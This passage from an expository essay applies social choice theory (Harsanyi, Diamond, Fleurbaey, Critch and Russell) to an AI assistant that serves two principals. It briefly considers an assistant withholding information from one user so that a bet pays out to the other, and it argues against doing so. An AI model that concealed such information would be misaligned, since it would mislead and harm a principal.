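This rule also fails Harsanyi's requirements for the assistant. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, shows that Nash's solution can't be interpreted as the choice of someone who obeys the expected-utility axioms. Such a person never strictly prefers randomizing among options to taking the best one. The product rule violates this because it ranks the coin toss above both the concert and the hike.

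### Judging before the problem is known

So far, a designer could accept the product rule and its changing weights, because each booking is efficient. The objection to the rule arises when Alice and Bob choose a policy in advance. Suppose they agree now that next weekend is equally likely to be an ordinary one or a festival one.

| Policy | Ordinary weekend (Alice, Bob) | Festival weekend (Alice, Bob) | Expected beforehand (Alice, Bob) |
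|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin either way (product rule) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.5 |
| Hike on an ordinary weekend; festival with 90% chance, otherwise the hike, on a festival weekend | 0, 1 | 1.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.55 |

Both people prefer the second policy. On an ordinary weekend, Alice gives up 0.5 and Bob gains 0.5. On a festival weekend, Bob gives up 0.4 and Alice gains 0.8. The product rule does not take account of this difference in how much one person gains for what the other gives up, so it is efficient on each weekend but inefficient ex ante, judged by people's prospects before they know which weekend it will be.

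To avoid this, a policy must maximize a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities with the same weights on both kinds of weekend. Choosing a policy for both is a single decision problem, so by the lemma, a policy that is Pareto-optimal ex ante maximizes w1 times Alice's overall expected utility plus w2 times Bob's, for some weights. That total is half the weighted sum on an ordinary weekend plus half the weighted sum on a festival weekend. The assistant can choose separately for each kind of weekend, so the total is maximized only if each sum is. The better policy in the table meets this condition with weights of 1:2, since the hike has the highest sum on an ordinary weekend and every mixture ties on a festival weekend.

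*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) turns this concern about timing into a theorem about rules for choosing in any such problem. A rule that is Pareto-optimal and satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian. Roughly, linearity requires that applying the rule before the uncertainty resolves give the same expected result as applying it afterwards. The product rule fails this condition here. Applied beforehand to the two weekends together, it would book the hike on an ordinary weekend and the festival on a festival weekend, for expected utilities of (1, 0.5) instead of the (0.75, 0.5) it gives when applied afterwards.

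Equalizing people's gains causes a similar loss. This rule gives each person 0.5 on an ordinary weekend and 2/3 on a festival weekend, an average of about 0.58. A policy that equalized their prospects beforehand would give each of them an average of 2/3.

Much the same reasoning applies when all the decisions occur, as long as each person's total utility is the sum of what each decision contributes. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue that agents who act separately must all maximize the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome together. If two copies of an assistant handled the two weekends with different weights, Alice and Bob could lose in the same way.

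Rescaling utilities separately for each problem recreates the difficulty. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) reports that maximizing the sum of proportional gains is ex ante efficient, unlike Nash's solution. But if the assistant measures Alice's gain as a share of the best she could get that weekend, it divides her utility by 1 on an ordinary weekend and by 2 on a festival weekend. Her relative weight then changes as it did under the product rule, and the two fair coin tosses are maximizers again. To avoid this, the assistant has to set the scales once for both weekends.

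### What the argument assumes

Efficiency within one problem doesn't determine an objective for the assistant to use in the next. Ex ante efficiency requires fixed weights across the problems Alice and Bob consider together, but it doesn't determine what those weights are. An assistant with weights of 2:1 in Alice's favor books whatever she wants on both kinds of weekend, and its policy is ex ante efficient too.

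Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, the argument doesn't assume that the assistant obeys the expected-utility axioms. It does assume that Alice and Bob obey them, that their utilities stay the same from now until the weekend, and that they agree on how likely a festival is. If their beliefs differed, an efficient policy might have to change the weights on their utilities as the assistant observes more. Their utilities don't need a common scale, because rescaling either person's numbers wouldn't change which policy in the table that person prefers.

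The hardest assumption to meet is commitment to the policy. If the weekend turns out to be ordinary, Alice goes on the hike under the better policy, although a fair coin would have given her an even chance of the concert. She therefore has good reason to ask for the coin flip. If the assistant agrees, and does the same for Bob on festival weekends, planning ahead no longer has an advantage. Critch and Russell raise this worry about contracts that settle bets, since their benefits depend on the principals staying willing to uphold them. They leave the case where principals keep some control over the system for future work.

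A developer can write a commitment into software, but Alice can still stop using it. In this example, every ex ante efficient policy leaves one person with an expected utility of 0 on at least one kind of weekend, which gives that person a strong temptation to leave. A less extreme policy may last longer. The assistant could choose the concert with 40% probability on ordinary weekends and the festival with 58% probability on festival weekends, and choose the hike otherwise. This policy has an ex ante expected utility of 0.78 for Alice and 0.51 for Bob, which is better for both than the fair coins. No fixed weights would produce it. Both could do better still if they trusted each other to accept a bad weekend.

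## Whether the assistant must satisfy the expected-utility axioms

Unlike the argument from efficiency, Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the assistant ranks every lottery and that its ranking obeys independence. Independence looks reasonable for Alice's own gambles, but it is less obviously right for an assistant that has to divide things between Alice and Bob.

### One ticket and a coin

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only ticket left for a concert. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. An assistant that weights them equally is indifferent between giving the ticket to Alice, with utilities (1, 0), and giving it to Bob, with utilities (0, 1). By independence, it must then be indifferent between giving Alice the ticket and tossing a fair coin for it. This is because the toss stays equally good if we replace the outcome where Bob wins with the equally good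 outcome where Alice gets the ticket, and Alice then gets it for certain.

Diamond (1967) raised this as an objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. Epstein and Segal (1992) write in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that many people would consider the toss strictly better because it gives both people a fair chance. Unequal weights don't make the assistant prefer the toss, since it would then want to give the ticket to the person with the larger weight. Unanimity doesn't require that preference either, because Alice prefers to have the ticket outright and Bob prefers the toss. Anyone who wants the assistant to prefer the toss for its own sake has to drop independence for the assistant, though Alice and Bob can both keep it.

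Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions, which both apply when the assistant is indifferent between two lotteries. It must then also be indifferent between a 70:30 mixture of them and a 30:70 mixture, and likewise for any other odds. This is weaker than independence, which would make it indifferent between all mixtures of the two. And if Alice prefers one of the two lotteries and Bob the other, the assistant must strictly prefer a fair toss between them to either one, which independence forbids. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions hold exactly when the assistant maximizes a certain kind of quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities. One example for two people is

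W = λ(u1² + u2²) + 2u1u2,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = 0.5, giving Alice the ticket scores 0.5 and the toss, at (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.75. If λ were 1, W would be (u1 + u2)², which ranks options as the plain sum does, and the preference for the toss would vanish.

So an assistant can respect unanimity without maximizing a weighted sum, provided it violates independence. But it needs more information about Alice and Bob than a weighted sum requires. Adding 5 to all of Bob's utilities never changes how a fixed-weight sum ranks two options, but it can change how W ranks them. Epstein and Segal therefore interpret W by assuming a scale on which one person can meaningfully be called twice as well off as another.

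### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, calls the rationality postulates behind expected utility "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. In the ticket example, the case for them is that one person goes to the concert and the other stays at home however the assistant decides. Compared with giving Alice the ticket, the toss moves a 50% chance of going from her to Bob, who wants the ticket exactly as much.

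In a 1975 paper that Epstein and Segal discuss, Harsanyi also argued that even if chance did have moral value, life already contains plenty of it. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that determines people's talents at birth. If random allocation were fairer, a government could make life fairer by reshuffling everyone's genes, but most people would see no improvement in that. Similarly, if Alice asked for the ticket before Bob only because her train happened to be early, giving it to her already leaves the choice to luck.

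Epstein and Segal agree that natural and artificial chances count equally, but they don't conclude that chance is worthless. Their condition favours a coin toss only between options that the assistant considers equally good, and after a natural chance event it may no longer consider them equally good. This answers the example about genes, but their theory doesn't specify when to start counting chances. An assistant that counts from this afternoon tosses a coin for the ticket, while one that counts from before the train arrived may decide that Bob has already had his chance.

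Some reasons for tossing coins don't conflict with the axioms. Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of a seaman who had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". An assistant that maximizes expected utility can toss a coin for that reason too, if people would otherwise bribe it or suspect it of favouritism. Diamond's objection concerns a toss that has no such benefits.

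### After the coin lands

Suppose the assistant tosses the coin and Alice wins. If it then applies W afresh, giving her the ticket scores 0.5 and another toss scores 0.75, so it keeps tossing. Nobody gets the ticket, and anyone who charged a small fee per toss could collect it indefinitely.

Epstein and Segal answer that the assistant should judge each later choice as part of the whole plan, including the results that didn't happen. Under the plan, Bob would have received the ticket if the coin had landed the other way. Tossing again only when Alice wins would therefore give her a 25% chance overall and Bob a 75% chance. That scores about 0.69, compared with 0.75 for the original plan, so the assistant gives Alice the ticket.

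One of their examples, about health and money but adapted here to the concert, shows how much difference this makes. The ticket is worth 10 to either person. There are also two drink vouchers, and a person gets 2 from having one voucher or 3 from having both. The assistant maximizes the product of the two expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the ticket and give each person one voucher, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49. If Alice wins and the assistant recalculates from that point, it gives both vouchers to Bob, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But an assistant that always compensated the loser like this would give each person only 6.5 in expectation, and both would have rejected the policy beforehand. Judged as part of the original plan, giving Bob both vouchers when Alice wins yields expected utilities of 6 for Alice and 7.5 for Bob. The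 product is 45, less than 49, so the assistant splits the vouchers.

This is consistent, but Bob now has one voucher and no ticket, and the assistant's only justification is that he could have won. The plan also requires an accurate record of past tosses. An assistant that lost its memory between sessions would have no reason to stop after one toss. The opposing principle, which the economist Peter Hammond called consequentialism, is that choices should depend only on what can still happen. Epstein and Segal think Harsanyi tacitly assumes it in his criticisms. They reject it for social decisions, because a fair procedure would be pointless if everyone could ignore its result.

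### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, proposed a way to keep independence and still prefer the toss. On his view, "Alice has the ticket after a fair toss" and "Alice has the ticket because the assistant gave it to her" are different outcomes, because Bob suffers an unfairness in the second. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009, published 2010), Fleurbaey infers that, if so, Diamond's numbers must be incomplete, since they omit something that matters.

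Suppose being passed over without a toss is worth −0.2 to Bob. Giving Alice the ticket outright now yields utilities of (1, −0.2), which sum to 0.8, while the utilities from the toss still sum to 1. The assistant strictly prefers the toss and obeys all the axioms. It also has no reason to toss twice, because once Bob has had his chance, giving Alice the ticket yields (1, 0), which is no worse than another toss.

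But this kind of redescription can make almost any preferences satisfy the axioms. Bob might mind having a 30% chance less than having no chance and more than having a 50% chance, so the outcome has to include the chance he had. If every outcome includes a full description of the lottery that produced it, no two lotteries share an outcome, and independence rules nothing out. For example, the quadratic assistant scored the gift at 0.5 and the toss at 0.75. If we assign a utility of 0.75 to each result of the toss and 0.5 to the gift, that assistant maximizes expected utility.

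Pareto indifference restores some content. If neither Alice nor Bob cares whether the ticket came by a toss, the assistant must not care either. The theorem therefore remains informative as long as the extra detail in the outcomes is limited to what Alice and Bob care about. This limit is looser on the reading in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, which treats each person's ranking as a ranking of what is better for that person, not necessarily what the person prefers. Unfairness could then be bad for Bob even if he doesn't mind it, but an assistant that learns from his choices would have no evidence that it was.

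The 0.2 is also difficult to measure. VNM utilities come from choices between gambles, and here one of the prizes would have to be "Alice gets the ticket and Bob never had a chance". It is hard to see how Bob could face a gamble with that prize, because in the gamble he does have a chance. Broome's proposal works best for a definite grievance whose size we can estimate some other way.

### When both people prefer a gamble

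Fleurbaey's own objection is to the Pareto principle. Suppose the assistant can divide a prize so that Alice and Bob each get 0.5, or toss a coin for all of it, so that one gets 1 and the other gets 0. Both people are indifferent, so Pareto indifference requires the assistant to be indifferent too. Yet the assistant already knows that the toss will leave one person with 1 and the other with 0, and is only unsure who will win. If Alice and Bob knew the result, the winner would prefer the toss and the loser would prefer to divide the prize. Fleurbaey concludes that their indifference expresses only their ignorance and deserves less respect than these informed preferences.

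That argument breaks the unanimity, but it doesn't show that dividing the prize is better, because a fully informed winner would want the toss. Fleurbaey also needs the premise that the informed preferences of the worse-off have priority. Someone who accepts that premise will want the assistant to divide the prize even if the shares are slightly smaller, at 0.45 each, and both people ask for the toss.

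He doesn't think the assistant should override every shared gamble. If heads gives Alice and Bob 1 each and tails gives them 0 each, no inequality can result, and they are in the position of one person taking a risk. He thinks the assistant should follow their expected utilities in this case. This rules out a common way of favouring equality, adding up the square roots of people's utilities and maximizing the expected total. Under that rule, the assistant would choose a certain 0.4 for each person over the shared gamble, although both want the gamble and would end up equal either way.

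Fleurbaey instead scores each outcome by the utility level that would be equally good if everyone had it. The assistant again takes the square roots of the two people's utilities, then averages them and squares the average. An outcome of (1, 0) then scores 0.25, and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. The shared gamble also scores 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, which is each person's expected utility from it.

### Judging before or after

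Diamond and Fleurbaey both care about equality, but they disagree about when to look for it. An ex ante assistant compares people's prospects, as the quadratic rule does, while an ex post assistant compares how people end up. The difference is clear when a compromise gives each person 0.45:

| Rule | Compromise (0.45, 0.45) | Ticket to one person | Fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
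| Quadratic rule with λ = 0.5 (ex ante) | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fleurbaey's rule with square roots (ex post) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The quadratic assistant chooses the toss, as both people want. But it ranks the compromise above either result of the toss, so it is certain to get an outcome it considers worse than the one it declined. Fleurbaey calls this irrational and compares it to judging a change in the climate harmless because each region might gain, although every possible result is worse overall. His assistant avoids the problem by choosing the compromise against the wishes of both people. It is also indifferent between the toss and giving the ticket to Alice, so it doesn't answer Diamond's objection. The plain sum avoids both conflicts, but only because it ignores how utility is distributed. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that one can hold both the ex ante and ex post principles when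 the probabilities are given.

For an assistant that takes requests, overriding Alice and Bob when they agree seems harder to defend than doing what they ask, at least when the choice is about a concert. Overriding them becomes easier to defend if whoever loses would suffer a severe and permanent loss.

Fleurbaey also found a serious problem with his own approach. Suppose Bob gets 0.5 whatever happens, and Alice can choose between a certain 0.5 and a fair coin flip that gives her 1.01 on heads or 0.01 on tails. She prefers the gamble, and it doesn't affect Bob, but Fleurbaey's rule scores it at about 0.45 and forbids it. If we also require the assistant to let her gamble, it must rank her gamble above a certain 0.5 for both people. It must also rank that certainty above a shared gamble in which both get 0.74 on heads or 0.24 on tails, because the shared gamble is worth only 0.49 to each.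 Yet on heads, the rule ranks 0.74 each above 1.01 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, and on tails it ranks 0.24 each above 0.01 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. The assistant would have to rank the shared gamble below Alice's even though it prefers the shared gamble's result whichever way the coin lands.

The conflict arises for any aversion to inequality if the margins are small enough. Fleurbaey proves that to avoid it, the assistant must prefer whichever prospect has the higher weighted sum of expected utilities, for some weights that are never negative and not all zero. His proof uses a complete and transitive ranking, the rule against choosing what is worse in every case, and respect for people who share a risk that affects nobody else. It also assumes that utilities are comparable and that any combination of them can occur. Because the proof doesn't assume independence, dropping independence is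 not enough to avoid the weighted sum. A supporter of Diamond would have to reject one of the proof's premises, most plausibly the rule about what is worse in every case, on the ground that a result reached by a fair toss is better than the same result without one.

### Whether an AI system must be coherent

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question a different axiom, completeness. Many writers on AI have expected sufficiently capable systems to obey all the axioms, because an agent that breaks them can be led through a series of trades to a result it considers worse than where it started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version of this argument the most extensive. He first defends completeness and then uses it to derive the other axioms.

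For a shared assistant, the argument might go as follows. In the earlier example, the developer can't decide between weights of 1 to 1 and 10 to 1 in Alice's favour, so the assistant leaves the museum and the concert unranked. The assistant has booked the museum, and someone offers to swap the booking for the concert. The assistant may accept, since it doesn't prefer the museum. Someone then offers to swap back for a fee that costs each person 0.02. The museum with the fee is also unranked against the concert, so the assistant may accept again. If it accepts both offers, Alice and Bob end up back at the museum, both worse off than if it had refused both.

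Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse a reply that Thornley and Petersen gave in separate 2023 papers. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the museum, the assistant refuses the museum with a fee and keeps the concert. Gustafsson's argument rules this out because he requires choices to depend only on what lies ahead. Epstein and Segal had to reject much the same requirement to stop their assistant from tossing again. Both solutions work, but they require the assistant to remember what has already happened.

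The assistant can therefore avoid a sure loss without complete preferences, but its actions still amount to a choice of weights. If it swaps the museum for the concert and then refuses to swap back, it acts exactly as weights of 10 to 1 would require, whereas refusing the first offer would have matched weights of 1 to 1. Unless the developer adds a rule for such cases, the result may depend on chance timing or on which person learns to make the offers.

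Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for many utility functions, and that the axioms alone predict little, because even a system that does nothing maximizes some utility function. These points weaken the claim that advanced AI will inevitably obey the axioms. They apply less directly to Harsanyi's premise, which is about how the assistant ought to rank lotteries.

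Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for leaving gaps in an assistant's rankings on grounds of safety and fidelity to people's preferences. People sometimes have no preference between two careers, and an assistant that ranked them anyway might push its users towards one. An assistant that adds up its rewards across every task also has a reason to steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Building on Thornley's work, they suggest that a system should rank all results that involve the same sequence of tasks, but leave results that involve different sequences unranked against each other. It would then try to do each task well without preferring to be given one task over another. They say it remains unclear how to build this at scale, and they don't claim it is the only safe design.

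Harsanyi's argument can still apply under this proposal. While the assistant is booking Saturday's outing, its preferences are complete, and if they satisfy the other premises, they must take the form of a weighted sum. But the proposal doesn't require the assistant to use the same weights for the next task. If the weights vary, Alice and Bob can both end up worse off over a series of bookings, as they did when the assistant tossed a fair coin on both ordinary and festival weekends.

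### What remains without completeness

If the assistant keeps the other axioms, the theorems on incomplete preferences show that weighted sums still represent its ranking, though there may be many such sums. With the two pairs of weights given earlier, the assistant must still rank the museum above the museum with a fee.

The result about efficient policies also holds, because it does not require the assistant to have preferences. Even if an assistant's ranking of options is incomplete, an efficient policy will make it behave as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, provided it can randomize.

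The developer can no longer infer from the axioms that the assistant has one set of weights, or that it ranks every pair of options. Fleurbaey's theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes a complete ranking. When the museum and the concert are unranked, the assistant could ask Alice and Bob which to book, but they disagree, which is why the developer needed weights.

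## When people disagree about the facts or about time

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider this restrictive because many disagreements are about what will happen rather than what people want. Alice and Bob may both hate getting wet and still disagree about Saturday's hike, because Alice expects rain and Bob doesn't.

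In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice, people choose between acts, which specify an outcome for each way the world might turn out. Anyone who satisfies his axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a personal probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. Alice and Bob may therefore prefer the same act even though their probabilities and utilities differ.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

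Critch and Russell describe a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They must choose the robot's policy before they or the robot have seen the cake.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
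|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| Whole cake to Bob if red, to Alice if green | 3 | 3 |
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Each person's column uses that person's own probabilities. Alice and Bob each think they have a 90% chance of getting 30 under the policy that gives her the red cake and him the green cake, so both prefer this bet to splitting.

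Suppose instead that the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes a sum with fixed weights, r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. The whole cake for Alice scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and the whole cake for Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if it is below 1/3, and they split the cake if it is in between. At exactly 1/3, splitting ties with giving Bob the whole cake, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice never gets more than half either way, so her expected utility is at most 20. The same is true of Bob when r is 2/3. No fixed weights give both people an expected utility above 20, let alone 27.

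### How the weights shift

An efficient policy still maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities if we calculate each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities. With weights of 1:1, the robot's choice for a red cake contributes 0.9u1 + 0.1u2 to the total, because Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. Seeing a red cake therefore moves the weights to 9:1. Alice gets the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's, so she gets it here. If the cake is green, the weights become 1:9 and Bob gets it.

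Critch and Russell's theorem extends this to any finite sequence of observations and actions. Apart from the earlier problem with zero weights, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w1 and w2, every action it takes maximizes

w1P1E1 + w2P2E2.

Here P1 is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed, given what it has done, and E1 is her expected utility from the action after her beliefs are updated on those observations. P2 and E2 are the corresponding quantities for Bob. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P1 always equals P2, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the robot maximizes a sum with fixed weights.

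A difference in beliefs doesn't always lead to an all-or-nothing bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, seeing red would move the weights from 1:1 to 3:2, and the robot would still split the cake. Both prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each. The starting weights matter too. With the original beliefs and weights of 1:5 in Bob's favour, seeing red moves the weights to 9:5, so the robot still splits the cake, and seeing green moves them to 1:45, so Bob gets everything.

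### Why this resembles Bayesian updating

In Bayesian updating, we multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what we observed, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The robot updates people's weights in the same way, and Critch and Russell use this resemblance in their proof. They imagine a biased coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w1 and on Bob's with probability w2. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's reward is her utility. If it lands on Bob's, the world works as Bob believes and the reward is his utility. The robot doesn't see the coin. Its expected reward from any policy is w1 times Alice's expected utility plus w2 times Bob's, so the best policies for this imaginary problem are those that maximize the weighted sum. After each observation, the robot updates its probability for each side by Bayes'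 rule, and those probabilities are the new weights.

But the coin is only a device for the proof. When the cake turns out red, the robot learns that Alice predicted the colour better, not that her enjoyment matters more. It gives her the cake because both people accepted a policy under which the better predictor would get more. Critch stresses that this process uses the same algebra as Bayesian updating but has a different meaning.

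The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is a demanding assumption. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure of green, she might wonder what he knows and become less confident. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those updated probabilities must be equal. So if Alice and Bob both still favor the bet once their probabilities are common knowledge, they must have had different probabilities before they had any evidence.

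### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a simple robot of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The robot had two simulated principals, here called Alice and Bob. Alice wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. Bob wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice made each move fail 20% of the time.

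In the first run, moves always succeeded, as Alice believed they would. The robot headed for Bob's goal at first, but turned towards Alice's after eight successful moves. Alice gave each success a probability of 1 and Bob gave it 0.8, so each one multiplied her relative weight by 1.25. Eight successes multiplied it by about 6. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the robot's first move failed. Alice had considered this impossible, so her weight fell to 0 and the robot headed for goal 2.

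This shows a danger in being certain. If a prediction Alice was certain of fails, her weight drops to 0 and no later evidence can raise it. Her weight could have recovered if she had considered failure merely unlikely.

Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing side would be tempted to end the cooperation. At each step, they ran 100 simulations in the world as the loser believed it to be and recorded the average reward the loser could still expect. In the first run, Bob's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. In the second, Alice's collapsed after the first slip. The experiment involved no people, so it can't establish whether anyone would quit, but it shows that the loser may have little warning.

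### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far, the case for the bet has been that Alice and Bob both want it. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that this isn't enough. He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some expect it to end a way of life they consider backward, while the rest expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening a way of life they value. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organization no reason to fund the bridge.

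The cake bet has the same structure. Both people prefer it to the reverse bet, which gives the cake to Bob if it is red and to Alice if it is green. Alice thinks red is more likely than green and wants the cake herself. Bob disagrees on both points, so the two disagreements cancel out.

Mongin argues that whoever decides for a group needs reasons, and that under the Pareto principle these can come only from the members' own reasons. When those conflict, the principle provides no way to choose between them. On his view, then, the robot has no duty to carry out the bet just because both people want it. But he doesn't conclude that the decider must do the opposite of what everyone wants, so the robot doesn't have to refuse either.

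In another example, from Gilboa and colleagues, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each must think his chance of winning is above 5/6. They can't both be right, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to rank the duel above not fighting just because both men do.

Following such agreements also conflicts logically with having beliefs of one's own. Suppose the robot weights Alice and Bob equally and has a single probability for red. Whatever that probability is, the bet has an expected total of 30 and splitting has a total of 40, so the robot splits the cake although both people prefer the bet. Mongin showed in 1995 that this problem is general. If people's utilities and probabilities differ enough, a decider who satisfies Savage's axioms and prefers whatever everyone prefers must adopt one person's probabilities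 or one person's utilities, and under strong Pareto no such decider exists.

Critch and Russell's robot avoids the impossibility result by violating Savage's axioms. It prefers to give the cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, although neither person cares about the colour. In Savage's theory, a person's ranking of outcomes can't depend on an event in this way.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

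Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, the restricted Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two options, and everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome under both, the assistant must be indifferent too. The condition still applies to a coin toss between the concert and the hike, but not to the cake bet, because Alice and Bob disagree about who is likely to get the cake.

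Gilboa and colleagues prove that if the people and the assistant each maximize expected utility using their own probabilities, this condition holds exactly when the assistant's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities (plus a constant) and its probability for any event is a weighted sum of theirs, with probability weights that add up to 1. The two sets of weights can differ, so the assistant could count Alice's and Bob's enjoyment equally while giving her forecasts three times the weight of his. Ruling out negative weights requires stronger conditions.

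Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines how to combine disputed ones. The proof starts with an event that Alice and Bob both consider 50% likely. For each of them, booking the concert if it happens and the hike if it doesn't is exactly as good as the reverse. The assistant must therefore be indifferent between the two plans. If it prefers one activity to the other, it must also consider the event 50% likely. We can plot every event on a graph, with Alice's probability on one axis and Bob's on the other. Gilboa and colleagues show that the assistant's probability depends only on an event's position on this graph and changes at a constant rate along any straight line. As with utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, it must therefore be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, here with no added constant because an impossible event must get 0. The argument assumes that people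 can divide any event into less likely ones as finely as they wish.

This assistant gives equal weight to Alice's and Bob's beliefs and to their utilities, so it puts the chance of a red cake at 50% and splits the cake. It can still learn who predicts better. Suppose Alice expects 90% of a baker's cakes to be red, and Bob expects 90% to be green. After one red cake, the assistant gives Alice's forecast nine times the weight of Bob's and puts the chance that the next cake is red at 82%. It still counts their enjoyment equally. Critch and Russell's robot would also favour Alice when dividing the next cake, which Desai and colleagues admit is "a little counterintuitive".

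*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) suggests a way to reject bets without ignoring every agreement between people whose beliefs differ. It counts a unanimous preference only if everyone would still have it under some single set of probabilities. The cake bet fails this test because Alice needs the chance of red to be above 2/3 and Bob needs it below 1/3. But suppose a founder puts her company's chance of success at 90% and doesn't want to risk her own money, while an investor puts it at 30% and is willing to pay the costs in return for half the profit. Both would want this deal at either probability, so it passes. The test has a practical advantage for an assistant, since it requires knowing people's utilities but not their beliefs.

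*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* instead proposes considering only beliefs that society finds reasonable, and derives the same separate averaging of beliefs and utilities. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014), by contrast, worry that weakening the Pareto condition lets society contradict what everyone wants. For example, an assistant that splits the cake goes against what all its users want.

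### When the assistant knows more than its users

Averaging people's beliefs can give a badly wrong answer when the assistant could work out something that none of them knows. Mongin shows this with an urn of mostly black balls. Suppose 10% are white. Alice and Bob each draw one ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then tell the assistant, but not each other, how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even.

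Suppose both drew white. Alice thinks the number is even only if Bob drew white too, so she answers 10%, and Bob answers 10% for the same reason. Any average of their answers is 10%. But someone who had drawn black would have answered 90%, so the assistant can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even. It should reject the 10% estimate that Alice and Bob share, and they would reject it too once they heard each other's answers.

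*Bayesian social aggregation (2024)* makes a similar point against the restricted Pareto condition. The condition can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information.

The same problem affects the cake bet. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) notes that settling bets gives a socially worse result when the assistant has better information than the people it serves, and suggests trying to bring their probabilities together. Suppose the baker tells the assistant that the cake is red before Alice and Bob agree to the bet. If the assistant says nothing and carries out the bet, Alice gets the whole cake, and Bob gets nothing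 because he didn't know what the assistant knew. If it tells them both, Bob will no longer want the bet.

Critch and Russell's theorem assumes a disagreement that the assistant can't resolve. Here the assistant can resolve it by passing on the baker's message, so the theorem is no reason to keep quiet. Alice might complain that this deprives her of a bet she was about to win. Critch and Russell suggest that future systems could help principals share information, perhaps in exchange for adjustments to their weights, which would give people like Alice a reason to reveal what they know.

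The assistant's choice is harder if Bob hears the message and doesn't believe it. Compared with splitting the cake, the bet always gives the winner 10 more and the loser 20 less. It seems reasonable to let Bob take that risk with a cake once he has heard the evidence. If he were staking his home, the case for the assistant refusing would be much stronger. The economist Qu has proposed a version of the Pareto criterion that can justify "benevolent paternalism" towards trades based on conflicting beliefs.

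If the assistant learns the colour only after the agreement, refusing to pay Alice would break that agreement, because the bet was about what the assistant would see.

### Different discount rates

Alice and Bob may agree about every fact and still disagree about how much the future matters. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor of 0.9 means a reward tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts 0.81 times as much. Pitis shows that combining the preferences of people with different discount factors causes problems similar to those that arise when people have different beliefs.

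His main example is one person torn between work and play, but it works equally well with two people. Each day, a household robot can either play games with Alice or work on Bob's garden. A day of games is worth 0.5 to Alice, whose discount factor is 0.5. A day of gardening is worth 0.3 to Bob, whose discount factor is 0.9. Their total discounted utilities under four plans are:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
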